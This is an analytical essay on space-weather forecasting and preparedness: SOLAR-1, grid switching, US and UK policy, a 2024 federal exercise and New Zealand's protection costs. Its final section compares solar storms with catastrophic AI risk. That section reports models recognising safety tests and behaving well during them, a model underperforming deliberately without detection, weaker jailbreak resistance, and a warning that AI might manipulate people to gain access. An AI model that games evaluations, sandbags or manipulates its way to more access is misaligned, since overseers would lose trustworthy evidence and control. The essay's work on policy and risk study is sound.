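NOAA's *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026* (2026) announced the start of service at L1 for the first American satellite built only for continuous, operational monitoring of the Sun. SOLAR-1 delivers images of a CME within 30 minutes, while images from the older SOHO research spacecraft can take up to eight hours, according to PreventionWeb's *NOAA's SOLAR-1 enters new era of space weather monitoring*. SOLAR-1's solar wind readings arrive within five minutes.

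"It means more time to act," says Clinton Wallace, the director of the Space Weather Prediction Center. The extra time applies mainly to watches, which forecasters can now issue sooner. The gain may be smaller than the comparison with SOHO suggests, since NOAA already had a coronagraph on GOES-19, launched in 2024. SOLAR-1 cannot lengthen the final warning much because it is at the same distance from Earth as its predecessors. With an extreme CME, a five-minute delay in the data could use up almost half of that warning.

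The spacecraft may be more valuable as a replacement. NOAA's *SOLAR-1 Press Kit* lists three observatories at L1, launched in 1995, 1997 and 2015, that have outlived their intended lives and are short of resources such as fuel. If they had failed without a successor, forecasters would have lost their best evidence of a CME's magnetic direction.

Other researchers are trying to turn the readings from L1 into local forecasts. In 2016, NOAA adopted a model that gives separate predictions for areas of 350 square miles up to 45 minutes ahead, according to the University of Michigan's *Solar storms regional forecasts now possible* (2016). Predicting GIC is harder. The traditional method first predicts changes in the magnetic field and works only about 10 minutes ahead. Meteorological Technology International describes a machine-learning method that skips this step and gives up to an hour's warning.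 Sidik reports in *U.K. Space Weather Prediction System Goes Operational* that a UK system called SAGE made two forecasts of GIC 30 minutes ahead during a storm, and the value it later calculated in real time fell between them. One case is encouraging but proves little, especially since the two forecasts could have been far apart.

In September 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* presented a machine-learning system that predicts where a storm is likely to cause damage, 30 to 60 minutes before it arrives. An operator could do much more with a list of threatened places than with a G-level. However, extreme storms are difficult for any system that learns from examples because there are so few of them, and transformer failures with a proven link to a storm are rarer still. The lead time is also about how long solar wind takes to travel from L1 to Earth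 at 400 to 800 km per second. A Carrington-like cloud would travel much faster, so the warning would be shorter.

Forecasts with longer lead times have to start from observations of the Sun. *AI Spots Hidden Solar Storm Signs 9 Hours Early* (Tognetti, 2026) describes a tool from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and *Improving Alerts of Hazardous Solar Gusts* (Stanley, 2026) reports on a model that predicts the speed of the solar wind at Earth four days ahead. Both could give operators more time to prepare, but neither an early sign of solar activity nor a forecast of wind speed shows which way a CME's magnetic field will point.

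### What operators can do in time

Because reliable evidence comes late, operators do best to start with reversible steps that cause little disruption. When forecasters issue a watch, a power company can postpone maintenance, bring idle lines back into service and ensure enough staff are available. It can leave more disruptive steps until the spacecraft at L1 detect a southward magnetic field, provided it has planned them in advance, because half an hour is only enough time to carry out a plan. This is a practical argument for the operating procedures that US rules require.

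One grid operator in the IDA review combines the G-scale with its own measurements of GIC and the local magnetic field. At G4, it tells staff to prepare. At G5, it may bring lines and power stations back into service, rearrange the network to reduce the total GIC, and meet with the rest of the industry to coordinate. This works for a storm that builds up over hours, but waiting for a G5 alert would be risky in a storm like that of March 1989, because the alert may come after the damage is done. Québec's grid collapsed nearly eighteen hours before that storm peaked.

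New Zealand tested such a plan during the Gannon storm. On 11 May 2024, the national grid company, Transpower, declared a grid emergency and switched off several lines in the South Island as a precaution, without cutting power to customers. Disconnecting a line stops GIC from flowing through it, so engineers who choose the right lines can steer current away from vulnerable transformers. Transpower had worked with university researchers to decide which lines to disconnect. The researchers simulated an extreme storm and found that the plan would cut the total GIC in the network by 16% and reduce it at 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk.

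A 16% cut is modest, but switching costs very little compared with new equipment. The lack of damage in May 2024 does not prove that the switching prevented any, because many grids that did less were also unharmed. The episode is better evidence that a national grid can make the change during a real storm without causing a blackout.

Airlines also step up their response as the storm grade rises. At G2 or S2, they typically consult forecasters and air traffic services. At G3 or S3, they consider routes with satellite coverage and load extra fuel in case the aircraft has to fly lower. At S4, they plan flights at lower altitudes and advise crews already in the air to descend. Because the S-scale is a poor measure of radiation inside an aircraft, some of these descents may not protect anyone.

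### What does a false alarm cost?

Every precaution has drawbacks. An aircraft burns more fuel at a lower altitude, and a longer route delays its passengers. Postponed maintenance still has to be done. Switching off lines leaves a grid with fewer alternative paths for power if an ordinary fault occurs, so doing so needlessly can slightly raise the risk of a blackout.

A standard rule in weather forecasting is to take a precaution when

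p > C / L

where p is the chance of a damaging storm, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a precaution costs $100,000 and would avoid $5 million in damage. It is then worth taking whenever the chance of a damaging storm is above 2%. An operator who acts each time the chance is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten and will still save money. False alarms are therefore no sign of a bad policy when precautions are cheap.

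However, the rule requires a probability, which a G4 watch does not give. Pechkis and colleagues recommend that NOAA work out how to state the probability of a storm and the uncertainty of its forecasts, citing research in which people given this information often made better decisions. The rule also leaves out reaction fatigue, so it understates the harm of false alarms if operators respond a little less carefully after each one. Clear probabilities might reduce this fatigue, because an operator told that a storm has a 10% chance has less reason to feel misled when none comes.

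### Recognising a storm that has already begun

After a disruption has started, space weather information can also keep people from mistaking interference from a solar storm for deliberate jamming. Military users told the IDA reviewers that they need to tell the two apart.

The most dangerous known case was on 23 May 1967, when American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain all appeared to be jammed at once. The radars were there to detect Soviet missiles, so the US military could have taken deliberate jamming as an act of war. The Air Force prepared more nuclear-armed aircraft for take-off. The North American air defence command's solar forecasters then reported that radio waves from a powerful solar flare in progress could explain the interference. Their report reached senior commanders in time, and the aircraft stayed on the ground.

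The forecasters needed to be on duty, to have observations of the Sun within minutes and to have commanders who would listen to them, but they did not need to predict the flare. The Air Force had built up its solar monitoring only in the preceding years.

Today's R-scale grades a flare's X-rays, so it would not directly measure the solar radio burst that disrupted the radars in 1967. Such bursts can occur with or without a flare. In December 2023, one disrupted aviation communications more severely than NOAA's real-time data, watches and warnings had indicated.

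## Who organises and pays for preparation between storms?

Preparing for a severe solar storm depends on spending money during long periods when little happens, as the Air Force did when it monitored the sun before 1967. In the United States, a committee run from the White House coordinates the work, Congress decides each year how much to spend, and utilities pay to protect the grid. In the United Kingdom, solar storms are on a national list of serious risks, and government departments are supposed to plan for them. Both countries have built respected forecasting services but made much less progress deciding who would do what in an emergency.

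### How solar storms got onto the US agenda

The United States has never had a solar storm blackout as large as Québec's, and space weather reached the federal agenda through a series of small administrative steps. Lipiec and Humphreys (2022), in *Space Weather*, trace these steps to 1995, when the Department of Commerce set up a programme to coordinate agencies. In 2010, Congress told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to improve the country's preparedness. In 2014, that office set up the Space Weather Operations, Research, and Mitigation (SWORM) task force. According to *Activities of the White House Space Weather Operations, Research, and Mitigation Subcommittee*, this was the first time that scientists, national security officials and emergency managers had planned together for the risk across the federal government.

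SWORM published a national strategy in 2015 and a revised one in 2019, after a change of president. Also in 2019, President Trump signed an order on electromagnetic pulses, the bursts of energy that a nuclear explosion can produce. The order classed geomagnetic disturbances as one kind of pulse, which probably widened support for preparedness by giving people who worried mainly about an attack a reason to care about solar storms. Lipiec and Humphreys judge that the 2019 policies put protecting infrastructure ahead of research and forecasting, reversing earlier priorities. The order also required agencies to look for ways to compel private companies to invest in protection, whereas most federal programmes of this type are voluntary.

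A later president can cancel an executive order, so supporters also wanted a law. Getting one took five years, although hardly anyone opposed it by the end. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five Years in the Making, Space Weather Bill Finally Clears Congress* reports that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *PROSWIFT Act* (2020), made the coordinating group a legal requirement.

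| Year | Step | What it required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NASA Authorization Act | White House science office to coordinate agencies | SWORM, in 2014 |
| 2015 | First strategy and action plan | Among other things, rehearsals of the federal response | White House exercises in 2018 and 2022, and a fuller one in 2024 |
| 2016 | Executive order | A federal operating concept for an approaching storm | Published in May 2019; it told agencies to assess their own weaknesses, and few did |
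| 2019 | Revised strategy | Protect assets, improve forecasts, plan the response | Progress on most actions by 2023, but little on costs or satellite failures |
| 2020 | PROSWIFT Act | An advisory group, backup for ageing satellites, reviews of benchmarks | Advisory group in 2021; SOLAR-1 in service in June 2026 |
| 2023 | Implementation plan | 93 actions over five years | NOAA's storm scales, one of the items, still unrevised in late 2026 |

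### What the law and the plans left out

PROSWIFT mainly covers observing and forecasting. It orders NASA to keep the old SOHO spacecraft running for as long as its data are good, and NOAA to find a reliable backup for it. It also creates an advisory group of up to 15 people, divided equally among academics, space weather companies and users of forecasts. The Act does not require anyone to protect a power grid. The five agencies it names to the coordinating group do not include the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, which would have to deal with a long blackout. The White House may add others, and both departments do take part.

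In January 2023, the SWORM Subcommittee reported some solid achievements in its *Implementation Status of the National Space Weather Strategy and Action Plan*. Scientists had nearly finished a national survey of how well the ground conducts electricity, and the Department of Energy had installed one device to block GIC and was working on a second. Other tasks had stalled. Agencies gave up trying to estimate in detail what a storm would cost essential services, because the uncertainties were too large. Satellite companies' worries about commercial secrets held up a database of satellite failures. Forecasts also lacked the information that senior leaders would need to act before a storm arrived.

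The review was more positive about federal plans for responding to a storm, listing "None identified" under "Gaps", but an exercise sixteen months later revealed several gaps.

In December 2023, the White House released the SWORM Subcommittee's *Implementation Plan of the National Space Weather Strategy and Action Plan* (2023), which assigns each of its 93 actions to named departments. Of these, 49 concern observation and forecasting, 27 protection, and 17 response and recovery. Counting actions is a crude measure, but it suggests that the shift towards protection in 2019 was limited. Many of the actions call for another assessment or plan. One of the more practical actions is to test ways of protecting a military base and report their cost and effectiveness.

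### The British approach

The UK government starts from a classified assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. The Cabinet Office keeps this assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register, which has included severe space weather since 2011. Officials plan for each risk using a "reasonable worst case", a very bad but still plausible version of the event. For space weather, this is a storm about as large as the Carrington event. Such a storm could disrupt air travel for several weeks, cut off power in some places and interrupt satellite navigation and timing. In 2022, the government estimated the cost at around £9 billion, a figure that the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) calls uncertain.

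In 2025, the government estimated the chance of a severe event in the next five years at 5–25%. If storms arrive at a constant rate, this implies one every 17 to 98 years on average. Nearly all published estimates of the chance of a Carrington-size storm are lower, and Britain describes its worst case as a storm that occurs every 100 to 200 years. The government's percentage may be higher because it also covers lesser storms. In that case, readers who combine it with the worst-case damage will overestimate the risk.

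Under the US grid standard, utilities must fix a system that fails the benchmark event. British departments use the reasonable worst case for planning, but it sets no level of performance that they must reach. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the government had never decided how resilient it wanted the country to be or how much risk it would accept. Past reviews of the British system also warned officials not to treat the worst case as a prediction, and advised them to consider other ways an emergency could develop.

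### "Completely hopeless"

In May 2021, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's most influential adviser until the previous November, brought up solar flares while giving evidence to MPs about the Covid-19 pandemic. He said the "current Government plan is completely hopeless" (quoted by Dodds in *The Spectator*) and predicted that a flare would create a worse situation than Covid.

The rest of his evidence helps explain the remark. According to the transcript, the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), Cummings asked the health secretary in January 2020 whether the country was ready for a pandemic. The health secretary replied that full plans existed, that officials regularly refreshed them and that pandemics were at the top of the risk register. Cummings told MPs that these assurances turned out to be "basically completely hollow". He blamed himself for not spending a Saturday going through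 the documents with outside experts. Solar storms were on the same register, so he had reason to doubt that listing them there meant the country was prepared.

Four months later, in September 2021, the government published its first strategy for severe space weather. The timing does not show that Cummings prompted it, since a national strategy usually takes longer than four months to write. The strategy contained twelve broad commitments but no targets or cost estimates, and it came with no extra money.

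The National Audit Office's findings partly support Cummings. In 2023 and 2024, the energy department, then coordinating the work, asked other departments for their plans and received few replies. It also had trouble getting senior officials to attend meetings. Some departments told the auditors they had other priorities or too few staff, and some were confused about what they were responsible for. The electricity and aviation sectors had the most developed plans. The government had not decided what it would want the public or businesses to do in a severe storm, or agreed any messages in advance.

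Local planning may be weaker still. In a parliamentary debate in July 2025, an MP complained that the local forums that plan for floods, pandemics and cyber-attacks often do not plan for solar storms (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

"Completely hopeless" is too harsh a description of the whole effort. The Met Office has run a round-the-clock forecasting centre since 2014, and forecasters abroad ask it for training and advice. It has also worked with the electricity industry on specialised forecasts. The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024, but nobody has yet held a full simulation with local emergency services. The science department formally took over responsibility for coordination in December 2025, asked for updated plans in February 2026 and is gathering evidence for a new strategy. The National Audit Office's *Government has more to do to boost the UK's resilience*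 recommends better testing of the plans.

### The American rehearsal of May 2024

On 8 and 9 May 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise to follow a solar storm from eruption to recovery. More than thirty departments and agencies took part. Federal officials, including staff from the White House and the National Security Council, met at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in Maryland. State, local and tribal officials met in Denver with regional staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), so the organisers could see how information passed between the two groups.

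The scenario began on 26 January 2028, with two astronauts on the Moon and two in orbit around it. It had four modules, and the participants in Denver joined for the last three.

| Module | Time covered | Main events | Problems for the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Solar drivers | 46 hours | Two eruptions, the second much larger | One agency suggests that a cyberattack has caused the radio failures |
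| 2. Geomagnetic storm | 6 hours | First CME arrives; storm reaches G4 | Officials contradict each other in public; about 30 minutes' notice of the second CME |
| 3. Intensifying storm | 11 hours | Second CME arrives; storm reaches G5 | Power fails across greater Denver; false rumours spread |
| 4. Response and recovery | About 4 days | Denver's airport is closed and a large transformer is damaged | Who gets scarce equipment first; two satellites are about to collide |

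The first problem was that many players did not understand the alerts. The organisers had modelled them on NOAA's real messages, which describe what is happening on the Sun and in space. Emergency managers wanted to know which places might lose power, communications or GPS. When forecasters explained how uncertain such predictions would be, FEMA's staff said they would "rather have more information with less certainty". Forecasters told the reviewers of NOAA's scales almost the opposite. Early, rough forecasts of likely effects might satisfy both groups if they stated the odds, as that review suggested.

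More information did not always help, however. When the second CME struck in module 3, messages arrived so quickly that they began to overwhelm participants. NASA's report on the exercise predicts the same in a real storm.

The most serious finding was that the United States had no detailed plan for a solar storm that covered all agencies and identified who would make final decisions about scarce resources. Very few organisations had followed the government's 2019 guidance to assess their own weaknesses, and several participants said they needed instructions on how to do it. Some NASA staff did not know whom to contact at NOAA or FEMA about public statements. Officials in Denver expected FEMA to supply ready-made messages for the public, but nobody had written any. A White House exercise two years earlier, in March 2022, had already shown that the government needed clear lines of internal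 communication.

The report also calls for better forecasts of a CME's arrival and magnetic direction, a public education campaign, more such exercises, and a classified exercise on national security. Participants worried that an enemy could take advantage of a solar storm, because its effects can look like those of a cyberattack.

In their feedback, 93% of respondents agreed that the exercise had improved coordination between agencies, and all agreed that it had generated important dialogue. The gaps that the exercise exposed are better evidence of its value than these ratings, because an average of 43 people filled in each form and they had just spent two days on the event.

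The organisers deliberately left out private companies and foreign governments. This may have made it easier for officials to admit what they did not know, but it also limited what they could learn. One federal agency that sells and transmits electricity took part, but the exercise could not show whether private utilities would report damage quickly or agree to share power. Sharing came up in module 2, when operators sent electricity from the Denver region to the Pacific Northwest, and by module 4 Denver needed it back. Participants also noted that no law requires satellite companies to report failures, which makes it harder to tell a solar storm from an attack.

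The Gannon storm approached during the exercise. NOAA issued its G4 watch on the second day, and some of the main participants had to split their time between the simulated storm and the real one. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *After Action Report of the 2024 Space Weather Simulation Exercise* (2025) calls the timing ironic, but it was also useful. NOAA and FEMA rewrote the daily briefing for emergency managers to describe likely effects instead of solar physics, and set up calls to share updates during the storm. The State Department passed NOAA's information to more than 260 embassies and consulates. These changes are the clearest sign that the exercise made a difference, although the Gannon storm did too little damage to test who would decide what in a long blackout.

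### What is protection worth?

New Zealand has the most detailed published comparison of ways to protect a grid. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much economic output the country would lose in an extreme storm, with and without various precautions. Transpower, the national grid company, supplied data and some of the funding, and employs one of the authors.

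The study assumes that operators or automatic switches would disconnect threatened transformers before the storm destroyed them, so no outage lasts for months. In its worst case, the whole country loses power for three days and regains it over the next three. Four methods of estimating the economic loss give a range of NZ$1.75 billion to NZ$3.58 billion, or up to 0.98% of a year's output.

The researchers compared the precautions in a more limited scenario, in which only substations with more than 500 amperes of GIC shut down. Most of the blackouts are in the South Island, and the North Island has to cut its electricity use by 20%. The first precaution is a plan for switching off selected lines, like the one Transpower used in May 2024. The second adds "islanding", which means separating part of the grid so that it can run on its own. The separated part would be a hydroelectric station directly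 supplying a large aluminium smelter. The last two also add devices that block GIC. Each device costs NZ$2 million.

| Precautions | Cost (NZ$) | Remaining loss (NZ$) | Share of loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.74–1.48 billion | – | – |
| Switching plan | 250,000 | 0.74–1.47 billion | About 1% | 28–55 |
| Switching and islanding | 500,000 | 0.65–1.32 billion | About 12% | 181–330 |
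| The same, with 12 blocking devices | 24.75 million | 0.34–0.63 billion | About 56% | 17–34 |
| The same, with 34 blocking devices | 68.75 million | 0.24–0.48 billion | About 68% | 7–15 |

The cheapest measures give the best return per dollar but don't prevent most of the damage. The switching plan looks like an excellent investment because seven engineers could write it in four weeks. Blocking devices cost far more but prevent more than half of the loss. Some of their advantage comes from assuming that engineers would restore power sooner if fewer sites were affected, which is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in a storm.

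The 330 to 1 ratio is probably too high. The NZ$500,000 for switching and islanding covers only engineers' time, but the scenario also assumes that the smelter's substation has agreed to block two transformers. At the study's own price for blocking devices, this would add NZ$4 million and reduce the return to between 20 and 37 dollars per dollar spent, which would still be very good value. The study also leaves out damage to the smelter. If the plant lost power for more than about four hours, the molten aluminium would harden in its pots, and replacing the pots would cost around NZ$500 million.

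More importantly, all these ratios assume the storm happens. A 100-year storm has about a 26% chance of striking within thirty years. If the equipment lasts that long, the expected return is about a quarter of the figure in the table, or 7 to 14 dollars per dollar for the switching plan and 4 to 9 for the package with 12 blocking devices. The next 22 devices cost another NZ$44 million and avoid a further NZ$94–153 million if the storm comes, so their expected return is only 50 to 90 cents per dollar. Counting smaller storms and damage to equipment would raise that figure, while giving less weight to distant benefits would lower it. On these numbers, a government should certainly pay for the planning and probably for the first 12 devices, but it could reasonably hesitate over the rest.

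### Why the money is easy to cut

Even a precaution with a good expected return is hard to fund. A politician serving a four-year term has about a 4% chance of seeing a 100-year storm, so the cost will almost certainly come before any benefit. When precautions work, the public may see only that nothing happened, which NASA's report lists as a problem for anyone who issues warnings. The benefits also often go to people other than those who pay. A grid company has to buy the blocking devices, but most of the losses in a blackout fall on its customers and on businesses that trade with them.

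Even finding out how much a country spends can be hard. The UK government does not know its total, partly because measures such as backup power also help in other emergencies. For the United States, Lipiec and Humphreys cite an official estimate of nearly $350 million for 2019. About three quarters of that, $264 million, went to NASA, which studies space and runs missions there.

US law does little to protect this spending. PROSWIFT assigns duties to agencies but sets aside no money for them, and the 2023 plan leaves all funding to the normal budget process. Dickinson, who led the work on the first national strategy, argues in *SpaceNews* that agencies have to request the money every year and Congress has to provide it. For example, NOAA's centre for testing new forecasting models received its first funding in 2023, with no guarantee of more.

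In 2025, the White House proposed moving NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center to the Department of Homeland Security, and planned cuts to future satellites. One argument for the move is that the department is responsible for emergencies and its staff would learn what the alerts mean. But it would separate the forecasters from the agency that runs their satellites and the rest of the country's weather service. The PROSWIFT Act might not have prevented the move, because it describes NOAA's forecasting role in a list of findings and does not require NOAA to keep it. The move had not taken place by November 2026, when NOAA was still publishing the centre's alerts.

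Cuts to satellites could do more harm, and the harm would take longer to appear. A satellite needs years of work before launch, so forecasters might not notice the effects of a cancelled project until the spacecraft it was meant to replace had failed. The cuts would also affect other countries. Britain has no space weather satellites of its own, and the Met Office relies on American ones under an agreement with NOAA's centre. The Met Office's forecasting centre has an annual budget of about £6.7 million, which would not buy a replacement satellite.

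Britain is paying for some independence through the European Space Agency. The government has committed about £300 million, just over half of the funding so far, to a satellite called Vigil. That is roughly 45 times what the Met Office's centre spends in a year. Vigil will watch CMEs from the side, giving better estimates of when they will arrive. It should launch in 2031 and operate for five years, and the government has not begun formal planning for what comes after it.

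## How does catastrophic AI risk differ from a solar storm?

Officials who pay for satellites and grid protection are preparing for a severe solar storm that most of them will never see, and officials preparing for an AI catastrophe are in much the same position. Researchers have compared AI risk with climate change, pandemics and financial crises, but apparently nobody has published a full comparison with solar storms. The parallels and contrasts with storms are therefore inferences from the evidence about each risk, unless a source is named.

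### What the two risks share

No modern power grid has experienced a Carrington-size storm, and no AI system has caused mass death or permanently escaped human control. Experts also disagree about the odds of both, partly because they define the events differently. Definitions of an AI catastrophe are especially unsettled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found disagreement about how capable the system would have to be and whether people could ever regain control.

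Either disaster would spread through infrastructure that private companies largely run. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, warns that Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, could disrupt power grids and banking systems. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not depend on AI, suggests how fast such harm can spread. According to the British policy institute Chatham House, the malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over a third of National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million.

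The benefits of preparing for an AI catastrophe are as hard to see as those of protecting a power grid from solar storms. A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses sales immediately and can never prove what would have happened if it had released the model.

### Prevention is possible

Governments cannot weaken a solar storm, so storm policy begins with forecasting and ends with repair. Developers, however, can change an AI system, delay it or decide not to build it. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models in 2026, it found that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An AI policy copied from space weather would omit steps like this, because it would treat the hazard as something developers and governments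 cannot change.

Prevention requires cooperation, however, because a government can stop only its own developers. Resources argues that without federal rules no American company has an incentive to slow down, and Chatham House considers progress on binding international rules stalled. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to bring advanced systems into increasingly critical uses, and they think it highly unlikely that society will indefinitely avoid the threat of losing control of AI.

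A country with no leading AI developer may have almost as little control over AI as it has over the Sun. It therefore has good reason to focus, as storm planners do, on reducing its exposure and vulnerability. But it can also decide which AI systems its utilities and ministries may use, and negotiate with the countries where developers are based.

### A hazard that changes within months

Engineers can use magnetic records from 1989 in a current grid standard because the Sun and the rock have hardly changed since. Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks,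 most of which involve software. If the trend continues for t months, the length grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

That is a factor of about 10 in a year and 32 over 18 months, the time FERC gave NERC just to propose a planning standard for solar storms. Over the five years a utility may wait between assessments, the factor would be about 100,000. The trend is unreliable that far ahead, but a test result from the start of such a period would clearly be useless by the end. Rules for AI would need either very frequent review or requirements that take effect whenever a model gains a particular ability.

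The measured pace seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time.

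It is much less clear how well the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI were improving as fast on real work as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put it about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so AI must also be improving more slowly on real work.

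Models also do worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Progress on such work could be several times slower than the headline figure and still be too fast for a regulator that took more than seven years to turn its objection to a benchmark into a full set of duties.

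### Models that recognise a test

The magnetic field behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some AI models show signs of knowing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra shows more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released less than three months earlier.

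Apollo Research had already run into the problem with the older model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intended), because it was so often aware of being tested.

A safety test is much less informative if a dangerous model can recognise it and behave well. As a hypothetical example, suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. The safe model is then about five times as likely to pass, so a pass is useful evidence of safety. But if the dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

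An AI model, unlike a power grid, might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A regulator can check a grid with a simulated storm, but to judge a model it would also need evidence that does not depend on the model being unaware of the test, such as monitoring during real use. Limits on what the model can access would help if the monitoring failed.

Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is better evidence than an obviously artificial test would give, but OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment results are limited by the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, and that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable.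 OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. Researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring in those experiments, so the result does not show that it is inclined to do so without that pressure.

Solar wind measurements can also mislead scientists, but Sivadas and colleagues could estimate the errors by comparing one spacecraft's readings with those of others. Errors caused by evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, are harder to correct because they could be largest in the most dangerous models.

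### Who profits, and who holds the evidence

Nobody makes money from solar storms or would lose anything if the Sun were quieter. AI developers, by contrast, sell the systems that create the risk, and a government that delays a model also delays any good it would have done. AI rules therefore have to overcome commercial resistance to reducing the hazard itself, as well as the usual reluctance to pay for protection.

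AI developers also hold much of the evidence. In the dispute over the grid standard, utilities kept details of their transformers private, but outsiders such as the Los Alamos researchers could reanalyse the magnetic records. Outsiders have much less chance of examining an AI model that its developer has not released.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the extent and limits of voluntary access. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could make the risk worse. But the redactions mean that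 readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, even though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An AI regulator would therefore need stronger powers to obtain evidence than FERC did, and would need them earlier. FERC ordered utilities to hand over storm measurements only after the argument about the benchmark had begun.

The difference in incentives is smaller than it first appears. Utilities do not profit from storms, but they save money if the benchmark is low, and Popik's account of the vote on the heating threshold suggests that this influenced the vote. AI developers also have some reasons to support regulation. Resources reports that developers have pushed for federal action for years, partly because they need it to deliver the returns their investors expect. OpenAI has also published unfavourable findings, including that GPT-6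 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Such disclosure is useful, but it is voluntary, so the company chooses what to disclose.

### Can repair begin?

A solar storm usually passes within days, and engineers can then start replacing any transformers it destroyed. Losing control of AI might leave nobody able to make repairs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery from those that permanently end humanity's prospects. They argue that the second kind calls for prevention, because people would have no chance to learn from the failure.

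A country with a 1% annual chance of an extreme solar storm should expect about one per century, and it would rebuild afterwards. If it had the same annual chance of permanently losing control of AI, its chance of avoiding that for a century would be only 37%. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the average annual loss works well for storms, but it works poorly for a permanent loss of control because the average doesn't reflect that the loss can happen only once and never ends.

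Resources magazine draws on an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change in 2014. An outcome can be so bad, and its probability so uncertain, that strong precautions are justified even if it is unlikely. The magazine adds that the worst AI scenarios might be only years away, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries off. Weitzman's reasoning supports taking AI risk seriously, but it is a poor guide to choosing between precautions, because a measure that would not work wastes money however high the stakes.

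Loss of control might also be temporary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report defines it as having no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues separate "bounded" cases, which people could contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, from "strict" ones that end in human extinction. Emergency plans could make a large difference in a bounded case, but they would help in a strict one only if they stopped it at an earlier stage.

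### No record of the worst case

Extreme solar storms are known to be possible because instruments and newspapers recorded several of them. The worst AI outcomes have no such record. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring, but these may be weak evidence about a catastrophe. Storm researchers can extrapolate from moderate storms to extreme ones because similar physical processes produce both. There is no comparable reason to extrapolate from a biased hiring program to a system that escapes human control.

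Officials planning for AI therefore have to rely more on expert judgement and on models of how a disaster might unfold. They also find it harder to win support, because sceptics can deny that the event is possible at all. But planners do not need an example of the whole disaster if they have evidence about its parts. Engineers already know how transformers overheat and how voltage collapses. Security experts likewise knew about the software flaw behind WannaCry before the attack, which Chatham House calls "unprecedented but not unexpected".

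### How far hardening would help

People have made solar storms more dangerous by building long power lines and relying on satellites, and this exposure keeps growing. Storm risk therefore changes faster than the Sun does, although still far more slowly than AI.

AI risk depends on infrastructure as well as on the models. Many of the disasters people fear would require a power grid, a hospital network or a bank to fail, and companies can strengthen all of these without first resolving debates about AI. Backup power and tested recovery plans are useful whether an outage begins with a solar storm, a cyberattack or a software error.

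Stix and colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems themselves. They think too little is known about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so they focus on where people use a system and what they let it do. They recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems and giving each system only the access its task requires. Storm planners similarly protect transformers without knowing how strong the next storm will be.

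The comparison fails if the hazard can respond to the defenses against it. A solar storm cannot find a way around a blocking device, but Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI system might manipulate people into giving it more access. Limits on that access would then last only as long as the people enforcing them could resist. Hardening infrastructure can also do little about harms that do not pass through it, such as an engineered disease.

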